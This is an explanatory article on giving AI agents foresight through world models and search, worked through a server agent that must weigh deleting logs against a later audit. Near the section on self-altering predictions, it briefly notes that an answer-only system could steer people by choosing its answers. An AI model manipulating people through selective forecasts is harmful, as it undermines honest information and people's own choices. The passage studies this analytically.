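# Building foresight into AI agents with simulation and search

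## What it means for an AI agent to look ahead

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer or moving a robot arm, with little human input between actions. An agent has foresight to the extent that it bases its choices on their predicted consequences, including delayed effects and effects outside the task. Designers can try to build in foresight by having the agent or a separate forecasting program simulate possible futures and search them for bad outcomes before the agent acts. They can also train the agent on many tasks and expect foresight to develop during training.

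The difficulty is much older than today's agents. In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three imaginary robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb will soon go off. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. One robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room and brings the bomb out with it. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon but hadn't worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb too.

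Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 works out that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels when the bomb explodes. The designers teach the next robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. The bomb explodes again while R2D1 sits outside the door, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

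R1D1 follows the instruction "consider all the consequences", which is too incomplete to be a design. Pulling a wagon has endless consequences, nearly all of them harmless, and nothing in the method leads R1D1 to consider the bomb before the wheels. R2D1's relevance test doesn't help, because the robot still has to produce each implication to test it. Dennett concludes that a planner must ignore most of what it knows and work with a well-chosen part, which it has to choose without going through everything.

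This is the frame problem, a name that people use for two things. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who coined it, meant a technical problem in planners that describe the world in logical sentences and deduce what an action will do. The programmer of such a planner has to write down what each action leaves unchanged. A blue block is still blue after someone moves it, and the planner needs a rule for that, plus another for picking the block up and another for giving it away. A general rule that blue things stay blue would fail, because someone could paint the block. With 100 properties and 50 kinds of action, that could mean 5,000 rules. In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson proposed avoiding these rules by assuming that nothing changes except what the action's definition lists. But Dennett points out that this brings back R1's mistake. Unless the definition of pulling a wagon mentions cargo,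 the planner assumes the bomb stays in the room.

Dennett uses the name "frame problem" for the wider problem behind the technical one. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines this wider problem as explaining how a system can be sensitive to relevance when relevance depends on context. The wider problem matters for current agents. A neural network that predicts the next situation directly has no list of rules for what stays the same, so the technical problem largely goes away, but something still has to determine which futures the network should predict and what to look for in them.

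### The basic terms, on a shared server

A fairly ordinary task for an agent might be to free space on a nearly full disk on a server that several teams share. The agent can delete the old logs (files in which programs record what they did) or compress them, which frees less space. In this example, with invented numbers, deleting the logs is worth 10 points to the task and compressing them is worth 8. At step 200 an auditor may ask for the logs, and if they are gone, the agent loses 100 points.

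The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action. It is usually a trained network that takes a description of the situation and outputs an action. A policy can run without any other components.

A *world model* is anything that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action in a given situation. It might be a physics simulator, a network trained on records of past behaviour, a language model that describes the likely result of a command, or a spare copy of the server. Repeatedly feeding the world model's predictions back into it produces a *rollout*, which is one simulated future. In one rollout, the agent deletes the logs, the other teams' jobs run normally for a while, and then an auditor finds that the logs are missing.

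*Search* means comparing possible courses of action by simulating where they lead. The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps the agent's calculation covers. If it is 50, no rollout reaches the auditor.

A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. Most side effects are harmless, like the noise of the wagon's wheels. The missing audit trail is a side effect from the moment of deletion, but it hurts nobody until step 200. This is *delayed harm*, which is damage that appears many steps after the action that caused it.

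Last comes the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, written γ, that shrinks the weight of an outcome with each step of delay. An outcome worth $r$ that arrives $t$ steps from now counts as $\gamma^t r$, so a rollout with planning horizon $H$ has the value

$$V = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^H r_H$$

One reason to use a γ below 1 is mathematical convenience, since it keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. Another is that distant predictions tend to be worse. The horizon and the discount factor both limit how much of the future affects a choice. A horizon ignores everything after a fixed step, whereas a discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later outcomes. At γ = 0.99, an outcome's weight halves about every 69 steps.

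### The engineered loop

*Engineered foresight* is foresight from an explicit simulation or search procedure that designers put into the system. Designs vary a lot, but most are some version of a five-step loop.

1. Propose actions. The policy, or some other generator, puts forward a few candidates: delete the logs, compress them, move them to another disk, ask the teams who still needs them.
2. Simulate. The world model runs each candidate forward into one or more rollouts.
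3. Search. A procedure compares the rollouts and picks which ones to extend or vary. If deletion looks fine ten steps on, the search can follow it further, or try a version in which somebody asks for a file.
4. Weigh. The agent combines the value, delay and probability of the outcomes into a score for each candidate.
5. Act or stop. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, observes what really happens and starts again. If every candidate scores badly, or the simulations disagree too much, it stops and hands the decision to a person.

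Dennett gives nearly the same sequence when he describes how planning feels from the inside. A person pictures a situation, imagines acting in it, "sees" the likely outcome and evaluates it. Dennett adds that introspection reveals nothing about how the "seeing" works. An engineer who builds the loop has to supply that part, along with much else that human planners do without noticing.

Each step can also fail on its own. If nothing proposes compression, simulation cannot save the logs. If the world model contains no auditors, none of the thousands of futures the search compares will include a request for a log. Rovatsos argues in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence* that search in general covers only what its designers included when they set up the problem, so it can miss even the side effects of carrying out the solution. His example is a hotel safe with a four-digit code. The model of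 the safe has three states (locked, unlocked, alarm) and two inputs (correct code, incorrect code), but no variable for whether there is money inside, so the alarm sounds for an empty safe just as it would for a full one.

A designer could add that variable, but the model would then have more combinations to cover. Three states and two inputs make six combinations, and a full-or-empty variable raises that to twelve. Every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number again. A server agent whose model tracked who might want each file, and when, would be much better placed to notice the auditor, but it would also have far more futures to examine before it could act, which was R1D1's problem.

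### Predicting, thinking to look, and giving weight

The word "foresight" covers three abilities that an agent can have separately: predicting an outcome correctly once the question comes up, thinking to raise the question, and taking the answer into account when deciding.

Dennett uses a variation on the bomb story to separate making a prediction from thinking to look at it. Suppose R1D1 has perfect knowledge of the probability of every detectable effect of its actions. It assigns probability 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.5 to the door opening outwards, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. Its probabilities are already perfect, but it still needs a way to find the last one among all the others. Dennett uses the case to argue that the frame problem is not the old philosophical problem of induction, which is about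 what to believe given the evidence, because R1D1 already believes everything it should. He writes that "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless its design lets it find the right fact at the right time.

The server agent could be in the same position. Its language model might answer sensibly when asked what happens if an auditor wants logs that no longer exist. The agent might delete the logs anyway, because a request for disk space doesn't prompt it to consider auditors. Asking a model about consequences therefore tests its predictions, while watching what an agent does tests all three abilities at once. If the agent deletes the logs, we can't tell from that result alone which ability was missing.

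Now suppose that the agent predicts well and has thought to look. It knows that the probability of an audit at step 200 is $p$. Compressing the logs is worth 8, and deleting them is worth

$$10 - p \times 100 \times \gamma^{200}$$

With γ = 0.99, $\gamma^{200}$ is about 0.134, so the loss of 100 counts as 13.4. Deletion has the higher expected return whenever 13.4$p$ is less than 2, the gap between the two options, so the probability of an audit, $p$, must be below about 0.15. Without discounting, the threshold is 0.02.

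| How the agent treats the future | What the loss of 100 counts as | Deletion wins if the audit's probability is |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting (γ = 1) | 100 | below 0.02 |
| γ = 0.999 | 81.9 | below about 0.024 |
| γ = 0.99 | 13.4 | below about 0.15 |
| γ = 0.98 | 1.8 | anything, even 1 |
| Horizon under 200 steps | 0 | anything, even 1 |

Suppose the chance of an audit is one in ten. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 values deletion at 8.66 and deletes, while an agent that doesn't discount (γ = 1) values it at 0 and compresses. Both have the same world model and have considered the same future, so better prediction would not reduce their disagreement.

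The table also shows that a small difference in the discount factor can change the agent's decision, even when both values sound patient. At 0.98 rather than 0.99, the agent will delete the logs even if the auditor's visit is certain, because the discounted loss is smaller than the 2 points at stake. This assumes that the designers included the 100-point loss in the calculation. If they only scored disk space, the missing logs would not lower the agent's score at any value of γ.

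### Where the idea comes from

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling, decades before anyone could build a system that worked this way. If an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, he wrote, it can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them", and react to situations before they arise. He gave the example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea but moved in step with it. Similarly, the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested their ideas on a model in a tank. For Craik, the whole advantage of a model is that it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. He also argued that a model must break down somewhere because it differs from what it imitates, either by having properties that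 the original lacks or by lacking properties that the original has.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results that nobody intended. Some of his answers, such as ignorance and error, are obvious. A more interesting one is the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider the later ones. Such a person doesn't lack knowledge but, in the terms used above, has either failed to look or given no weight to what they saw.

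In his book *Farsighted* (2018), the American writer Steven Johnson argued for using simulation in long-term human decisions. *Seeing into the Future* (Johnson, Dixon and Chokshi, 2018) describes some of the techniques he recommends. One is to write three stories about the future, in which things get better, get worse and get weird. Another is the premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team assumes that its plan has ended in disaster and has to explain how. In Next Big Idea Club's *How to Get Better at Predicting the Future*, Johnson says he thinks the premortem works because people who are asked whether they see any flaws in a plan tend to say that it looks great, but find flaws once they have to invent a story of how it failed. If he's right, the exercise makes people more likely to look for flaws without giving them any new information.

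Johnson writes about human deliberation and doesn't seem to be proposing a design for AI, but he does describe a machine that looks ahead. He says Google's original patent for a self-driving car included a "bad events table" of perhaps 15 things that could go wrong at a given moment, from a scraped mirror to the death of two pedestrians, each with a likelihood and a magnitude. He mentions it because he would like people to put a similar table next to their lists of pros and cons. His essay on AI risk, *Superintelligence Now!*, published by How We Get To Next, likewise treats prediction and simulation as things humans should do to protect themselves from AI.

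### Two positions

Advocates of engineered foresight want the loop, or something like it, to be an explicit part of the system, partly because this gives designers control. They can lengthen the horizon, change the discount factor or use more computation for search when the stakes are high. They can also read the rollouts afterwards to see whether the auditor ever appeared in them.

The other position relies on *learned foresight*, which a trained network shows without anyone having built in a simulation or search procedure. If an agent trains on enough tasks in which early carelessness causes it trouble later, the training will favour networks that act as though they had looked ahead, whatever goes on inside them. The position has several precursors. Rovatsos mentions researchers who built purely reactive systems and claimed that intelligence needs no explicit predictive model of the world,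 and others who argued that a realistic model would be far too complex to explore exhaustively. On Wheeler's account, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further and blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations. Dennett leaves open the closely related question of whether well-integrated routines would be enough to explain how he can make a midnight snack without conscious planning.

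One system can have both kinds of foresight. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first trained on 30 million positions from human games to predict expert moves, then improved by playing millions of games against itself. During a match, it also evaluated the positions that each move was likely to lead to. It learned which moves deserve attention through training, while its designers built in the search. So the disagreement is mostly about which kind to rely on outside games. For the server, an engineer who favors built-in search would give the agent a world model that includes auditors and a horizon beyond 200 steps. An engineer who favors training would train the agent on many cases where somebody came back for a missing file, until it compressed old logs without simulating anything.

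## The world model and how far it can be trusted

An agent that relies on engineered foresight can avoid the auditor only if its world model can predict an auditor. The model's ability to do this depends on its inputs, its outputs, and where its rules come from.

### Kinds of world model

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built simulator | Full situation and all actions | Next situation | Anything its designers didn't write in |
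| Learned latent model | Observations and actions | Compressed next state, reward | Details lost in compression |
| Value-only model | Observations and actions | Reward, value, promising moves | Anything that doesn't affect the score |
| Language model | Text describing the situation, and an action | Text describing what follows | Facts that the text never mentions |
| Program code | Structured situation and an action | Next structured situation | Whatever the program's author left out |

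People write the rules of a hand-built simulator. For example, the rules engine for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, takes the current board and every player's orders and returns the next board. The same board and orders always give the same result. Few situations outside games and engineering have rules that anyone could write down so completely.

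A learned latent model gets its rules from experience. In the Dreamer line of agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, a network compresses each observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called a latent state. From a latent state and an action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward. It can run long rollouts without generating images, so an agent can practise on a huge number of them instead of in the real world. But the numbers have no labels, which makes the agent's foresight harder to check. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares designs and reports that a Dreamer-type model gives the planner only a plan's predicted reward, while other designs return a latent state, a picture or a description in words.

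MuZero, a 2020 DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, uses a model that predicts the reward, the value of a position (the total reward to expect from there on) and which moves look promising. Its training doesn't require the model to be able to reconstruct the board. This is efficient for winning games but poorly suited to noticing side effects. If only disk space counts towards the score, a MuZero-style model of a server could predict the score perfectly without representing the server's logs.

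Language models can describe things that nobody listed in advance, such as an auditor's annoyance. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that take a web page, terminal output or conversation together with a proposed action, and return text describing what comes next. Some predict the entire next state, and this approach was about 99% accurate at each step in structured text games such as ALFWorld, which simulates a household. A web page can run to thousands of words, so models of the web often predict only what changes. This takes less computation, but in one comparison the survey cites, it was the format that lost accuracy fastest as plans got longer.

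A language model can also write a program that makes the predictions, which people can read and rerun. The risk is that the program runs without errors but describes the wrong situation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 135 world models of nine simple games, written by five language models. All but one passed a strict mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the researchers' reference model for the game. Most of the mismatches came from structure that the language models had added. In one game, Claude Opus 5 included bid levels that the instructions had ruled out, and its world model grew to 101 states.

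In open-ended situations, such as deciding who gets scarce resources, the pattern mostly reversed. Four of the five language models left out much of the structure the researchers expected. A mismatch isn't always an error, since people can reasonably formalise the same situation in several ways. Djaffal and colleagues also didn't test how well an agent would plan with the models that the language models wrote. Still, a mechanical audit won't catch a missing stakeholder, so that omission is more likely to go unfixed than an error that crashes the program.

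### How errors compound

An accuracy of 99% per step sounds good enough to plan with. But the chance that a whole rollout is right shrinks with every step. If each step is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent and never corrected, a rollout of $n$ steps is wholly right with probability

$$p^n$$

If a model predicts each step with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, the probability that a 100-step rollout is entirely correct is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Over the 200 steps between deleting the logs and the auditor's visit, it falls to about 0.13. To get 90% of 200-step rollouts entirely correct, the model would need about 99.95% accuracy per step, or one error in roughly 1,900 steps.

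The formula can underestimate the model's reliability, because many errors are harmless. A wrong timestamp in a simulated file listing, for example, usually has no effect on whether an auditor turns up. The formula can also overestimate reliability, because one wrong prediction may put the model in a situation unlike anything in its training data, where its next prediction is less reliable.

A world model's predictions of physical motion can go wrong within a fraction of a second. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that simulate four Atari games. They compared each program with the real game after holding one action for 8 or 16 frames, roughly an eighth or a quarter of a second, and counted a prediction as right only if the player's position matched to the pixel. Averaged over five planners, the programs were right 91% of the time in *Assault*,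 where the player slides a cannon along the bottom of the screen. Accuracy was 34% in *Alien*, 27% in *Skiing* and 19% in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game with ropes and ladders. Even small position errors grew over the following frames. The programs were also deterministic, so they couldn't represent enemies that appear at random, and an action that looked safe in the simulation could fail in the game.

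An exact-pixel test is strict, and a planner may not need that much precision. Dong and colleagues compared 56 pairs of world models that differed in accuracy. The more accurate model led to a better game result in 16 pairs and an equal one in 28, which leaves 12 where the result was worse. They regard accuracy as a useful proxy for success based on this evidence, but 16 better results against 12 worse ones is fairly weak support.

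### What shortens or lengthens the usable horizon

The simplest remedy for compounding error is to observe the real situation and replan after every action, as in the last step of the engineered loop. Each observation replaces the predicted situation with the real one, so old errors stop accumulating. This works well for mistakes that the agent can undo, but it is often least useful for the actions that most need a long rollout. It doesn't help much with the deleted logs, for example, because the observation that reveals the mistake arrives 200 steps too late.

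A world model can also be wrong about the current state, before it simulates anything. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a car that wants to change lanes but can't see its blind spot. The model may simulate several futures in which the lane is empty, and the car then moves into an occupied lane. Running more simulations would take a lot of computation and might still not reveal the uncertainty, whereas checking the blind spot would show whether the lane is empty. In their experiments, language-model agents did better in text games when they could query a record of where hidden objects could still be. The researchers built these records by hand for each game, so the result supports giving agents this information but doesn't show how a model would learn it.

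Some systems put a limit on prediction that better engineering can only push back slowly. In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially:

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the error in measuring the starting state and $\lambda$ is the rate of growth. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $a$, the horizon is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{a}{\delta_0}$$

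The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the starting state. If errors double every two days, measuring that state ten times more precisely adds about 6.6 days to the horizon, and a further tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6.

Weather is the standard example of a limit on prediction. Heninger writes in *superintelligence is not omniscience* that after about 10 days, historical averages for a place predict its weather better than simulations of the atmosphere do. He notes that short-range forecasts have improved roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially, and guesses that the problem gets exponentially harder. He concludes that no amount of intelligence can remove the limit, because physics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale and chaos can amplify it to a scale that matters. Weather services run many slightly different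 simulations partly to see when the uncertainty has grown that large.

Coarser predictions often stay accurate for much longer. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day in three months, but the typical rainfall for that month is well known. Heninger says that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are predictable even when their exact motion isn't. This can fail if the statistics drift unpredictably, or if the system can settle into several different patterns depending on how it starts. The server agent can usefully predict whether anyone is likely to want the logs without predicting who will ask for them or at which step.

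An agent also needs to predict less when it can choose where it ends up. A commenter on Heninger's post points out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot is controllable, rather than predicting its path through the chaotic parts of the table. Another commenter adds that this kind of control needs ongoing intervention and ends when the agent loses contact with the system. I think compressing the logs is like the good pinball shot, because it leaves the agent in an acceptable position whether or not the auditor comes.

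### Other people and institutions

The atmosphere has no plans of its own. Colleagues, customers and regulators do, and their choices often decide whether an agent's action causes harm. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested how well language models predict situations of this kind. Their central idea is to split the prediction in two:

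$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{history, own action}) = \sum_{\text{others' actions}} P(\text{others' actions} \mid \text{history, own action}) \times P(\text{next} \mid \text{history, all actions})$$

The first factor covers what the other people will do, and the second covers how the world responds once everyone has acted. To separate them, the researchers gave each model two versions of the same prediction task, one with every participant's actions and one with only the agent's own.

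The data came from about 22,000 seven-player Diplomacy games between humans who couldn't exchange messages, and from trading records for 4,176 markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models had to predict the next board in Diplomacy and the price change after an hour on Polymarket. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples from each source. They also prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, with low reasoning effort and no extra training, so the results don't show the best those two could do.

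These are the Diplomacy results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | All players' orders given | Only the agent's orders given |
|---|---|---|
| Whole next board right | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Whole next board right, movement phases only | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| Unit-by-unit score after a five-step rollout | 94.1 | 55.4 |
| Predicts a change where different orders made none | 29.4% | 59.6% |
| Plan succeeds inside the model | 55.6% | 82.8% |
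| Same plan succeeds in the game engine | 50.6% | 42.2% |

More training data widened the gap. After training on 320,000 examples, the same model predicted 93.8% of boards correctly when given every player's orders and 24.4% when given only the agent's. In movement phases, where players' orders conflict, the figures were 87.7% and 1.9%. The model had largely learned the rules of Diplomacy but could hardly predict the other players' orders.

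A whole-board prediction fails if even one unit is misplaced. Scoring each unit separately is more lenient, but Qwen3-8B still did only slightly better than a prediction that nothing would move. Given only the agent's orders, it scored 84.3 for the next board, compared with 81.5 for the no-movement prediction. Larger models and longer histories helped little. In a separate set of games with negotiation, letting the trained model read the agent's messages did not improve its board predictions.

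On Polymarket, showing Qwen3-1.7B the other traders' orders raised its accuracy by about 22 percentage points when the agent did nothing, but by only about one point when the agent placed a large order. An agent can therefore be good at predicting effects that it mostly controls, such as the free space after a deletion, and bad at predicting what the other teams will do next.

**Accumulating error.** The researchers then had the models predict five Diplomacy phases in a row, feeding each predicted board back in. Given every player's orders at each step, Qwen3-8B got the fifth board entirely right 13.2% of the time. This is close to the 11.7% ($0.651^5$) that the formula for independent errors gives, although the phases aren't equally hard. Given only the agent's orders, no model got any fifth board entirely right. When the researchers supplied the true board before each step, Qwen3-8B's unit-by-unit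 score at step five rose from 55.4 to 86.5.

On Polymarket, the trained models predicted the direction of the price over 24 hours more accurately in one jump than through 24 hourly steps, even though the step-by-step version received updated trading activity every hour. But GPT-6-Luna did much worse in one jump because it often predicted no change in price, which was rare over a whole day. No model, with either method, had a smaller price error than a forecast of no change.

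A planner needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and records of the past don't show that. We can check a model's predictions about this in Diplomacy, because the game engine can replay a turn with one player's orders changed and everyone else's held fixed. In many of these replays, the different orders led to exactly the same board, but Qwen3-8B predicted a change in 59.6% of those cases when it had only the agent's orders.

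Ni and colleagues explain that a model that has to guess the other players' orders may guess differently for each option. The comparison then mixes the effect of the agent's action with the difference between two guesses about everyone else. Supplying the real orders halved Qwen3-8B's error rate but didn't help the GPT-6 models, which predicted false changes more often. Part of the reason may be that they gave different answers to identical prompts. GPT-6-Sol was consistent in only three of the 17 groups of repeated prompts checked.

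**Plans inside the model and in the game.** In the last test, the agent had to finish ten phases with at least as many supply centres (the territories that decide the game) as it started with. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, chose the orders for the agent and its six opponents. Playing directly in the engine from 500 starting positions, the agent succeeded 65.0% of the time.

The researchers then had the same program play the agent's side against opponents simulated by a language model. In Qwen3-8B's simulation, the agent succeeded 82.8% of the time, but when the researchers replayed the resulting orders in the real engine, success fell to 42.2%. For GPT-6-Sol, the rates were 83.6% and 39.8%.

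Some of that fall comes from replaying orders that were fixed in advance while the opponents reacted to the real board. An agent that replanned every phase would presumably do better. But fixed orders can't explain why success inside the model was so much higher than the 65.0% in direct play. Exploitation of the model's mistakes can't explain it either, because DipNet wasn't searching for plans that the model rated highly. The most likely explanation is that the simulated opponents put up too little resistance, since success inside the model dropped to 55.6% when DipNet supplied the opponents' orders as well.

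The overconfidence got worse when the agent proposed several sets of orders and chose the one with the best predicted result. When the world model was given only the agent's orders, choosing among more sets raised the predicted gain but not the real one, an early sign of how planners exploit errors in their models. When the model was also given the opponents' orders, choosing among ten sets worked nearly as well as using the engine.

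The opponents here were a fixed program, and real people might be easier or harder to predict. Even so, the direction of the error is worrying for safety, because a server agent with this weakness would tend to predict that colleagues will never come back for their files.

Inaccurate simulations can still be useful for training. A policy trained on 1,000 real games and 1,000 simulated ones succeeded 53.5% of the time, against 54.0% for one trained on 2,000 real games. Errors matter less in training than in planning because the trained policy then acts on real boards, while a planner acts directly on what its simulation predicts.

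### Predictions that change what they predict

People can also respond to the prediction itself. In his 1936 essay on unanticipated consequences, Merton argued that a public prediction becomes a new element in the situation and can prevent the predicted outcome. His example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged them to organise and so helped to slow the trend.

Suppose the server agent tells every team how likely the disk is to fill up tonight. If it says nothing, the chance is 80%. A warning makes some teams postpone their jobs, so that announcing a probability $p$ brings the real chance down to

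$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$$

Announcing an 80% chance that the disk will fill up is wrong as soon as the teams read it, because the chance falls to 32%. The only accurate announcement is 50%, where $f(p) = p$. But if the aim is to keep the disk from filling up, announcing 100% works better than the accurate forecast, since it cuts the chance to 20%.

Other predictions reinforce themselves. A forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing may be accurate because depositors stay calm, and a forecast of 90% may also be accurate because they rush to withdraw their money. Scoring the forecaster on accuracy doesn't reward it for choosing the forecast that makes the bank more likely to survive. A commenter on Heninger's post concludes that a system which only answers questions could still steer people by choosing its answers.

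### How well AI systems forecast real events

AI systems have recently done very well in forecasting contests, which might seem to conflict with the weak results on Diplomacy players. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well forecasters assign probabilities to events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated from databases on subjects such as economic statistics and armed conflicts. A standard measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

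AI forecasting has improved quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments (lower is better). The institute projected that the two would draw level in late 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead and might stay ahead until mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several AI entries roughly level with the superforecasters, with overlapping margins of error. On 5 September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence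 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the parity claim. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human baseline comes from a single round in 2024. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), pointed out that superforecasters led on market questions in April, by 80.3 points to 75.8. Forecasters see the current market price for those questions, so it is hard to tell what they have added. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price they were given.

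Tournament wins are also only a rough measure of how AI systems compare with the best humans. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens them to exhibition matches. Still, the best AI systems now seem about as good as top human forecasters at this kind of question.

An agent deciding whether to delete some logs needs a conditional forecast of what would happen if it did. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts, such as how a party's election win would affect the chance of a market crash, from ordinary ones, such as whether the party will win. According to the post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Experts the author spoke to expected gradual improvement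 and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose the records show that people who delete old logs almost never hear from an auditor, perhaps because administrators mostly delete logs on servers that nobody audits. The forecast "if someone deletes the logs, an audit is unlikely" would then be accurate across all servers, but following it on an audited server would be a mistake. The agent needs to know what effect its own deletion would have on the server it is using, with everything else unchanged.

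Feedback is another difference. The companies behind the winning systems can give an AI a snapshot of old information, have it forecast events that have since happened, and adjust the system when it's wrong. An agent that deletes the logs never finds out what compressing them would have done. The agent also has to decide in the middle of a task, perhaps hundreds of times, whereas Telling the Future describes AI forecasters spending half an hour researching a question.

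Most importantly, someone else writes the tournament questions. They have already noticed that an event might matter, defined it and set a date, so even a perfect score on ForecastBench wouldn't show that the server agent would generate a question about the logs without being prompted.

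## Searching through possible actions

A world model can only predict the consequences of actions it is given. If the server agent never simulates deleting the logs and then carrying on for 200 steps, even a model that predicts auditors well won't help. A search procedure chooses which actions to simulate, and it has to leave out nearly all the possible ones.

Suppose the agent has ten possible actions at each step. Looking one step ahead takes ten predictions. Each of the ten resulting situations offers ten more actions, so there are 100 possible futures after two steps and 1,000 after three. With $b$ actions per step (the branching factor) and $d$ steps (the depth), the number of futures is

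$$b^d$$

A complete five-step search with ten actions per step needs 111,110 predictions. A language model that takes one second per prediction would need about 31 hours, and a model ten times faster would get only one step further in the same time. The auditor is 200 steps away, and a search that deep would have $10^{200}$ possible action sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These figures assume that each action has only one possible outcome. If every action had two, there would be $20^d$ futures after $d$ steps.

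### Model predictive control

Model predictive control keeps the cost down by simulating a limited number of plans over a short horizon. Engineers developed it for industrial plants, where a controller has to keep adjusting valves and heaters as conditions change. A common version works like this:

1. Generate a set of action sequences, each $H$ steps long, at random or with the help of a policy.
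2. Run each sequence through the world model.
3. Score the resulting rollouts.
4. Execute only the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe what really happened and start again from there.

Evaluating 500 sequences of 20 steps takes 10,000 predictions per decision, regardless of how many actions are available. Many versions also repeat the method's first three steps before acting, generating new sequences that resemble the best ones so far.

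The fourth step limits the damage from a bad prediction. Suppose the server agent's best plan is to copy the logs to a spare disk, check the copy and delete the originals. The agent carries out only the copying, so if the spare disk turns out to be full, it makes a new plan before deleting anything.

A 20-step horizon still stops well short of the auditor. Designers often deal with this by adding an estimate of everything that comes after the last simulated step:

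$$\text{score} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat{V}(s_H)$$

Here $s_H$ is the situation at the end of the rollout and $\hat{V}(s_H)$ is its estimated future value, usually from a trained network. If that network learned from servers where missing files caused trouble later, a situation without logs will score badly at step 20, so rollouts don't have to reach the audit. The foresight about auditors then comes from training, and the simulation covers only the first 20 steps.

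### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, spends more of its simulations on actions that look promising. It builds a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch is an action. Every pass through the tree has four steps:

1. **Select.** Start at the current situation and follow the branch with the highest selection score, then do the same at the next node, until the path reaches an action that the search hasn't tried.
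2. **Expand.** Use the world model to predict the result of that action and add the new situation to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** Estimate the value of the new situation, either by simulating quick, simple moves to the end or with a trained network.
4. **Back up.** Go back along the path and update the visit count and average value of every action on it.

The classic selection score for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

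$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the passes that took action $a$ in situation $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of passes through $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those that took $a$. The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

Suppose that after 100 passes the server agent has the following counts, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $c = 1$:

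| Action | Passes | Average value | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the logs | 60 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| Compress them | 30 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.19 |
| Ask the other teams | 10 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.28 |

On the next pass, the search tries asking the other teams. This action has the lowest average, but the search has tried it only ten times, so the average could easily be wrong. If asking keeps scoring badly, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to the other two actions. When the time is up, the agent usually takes the action with the most passes, observes the result and searches again.

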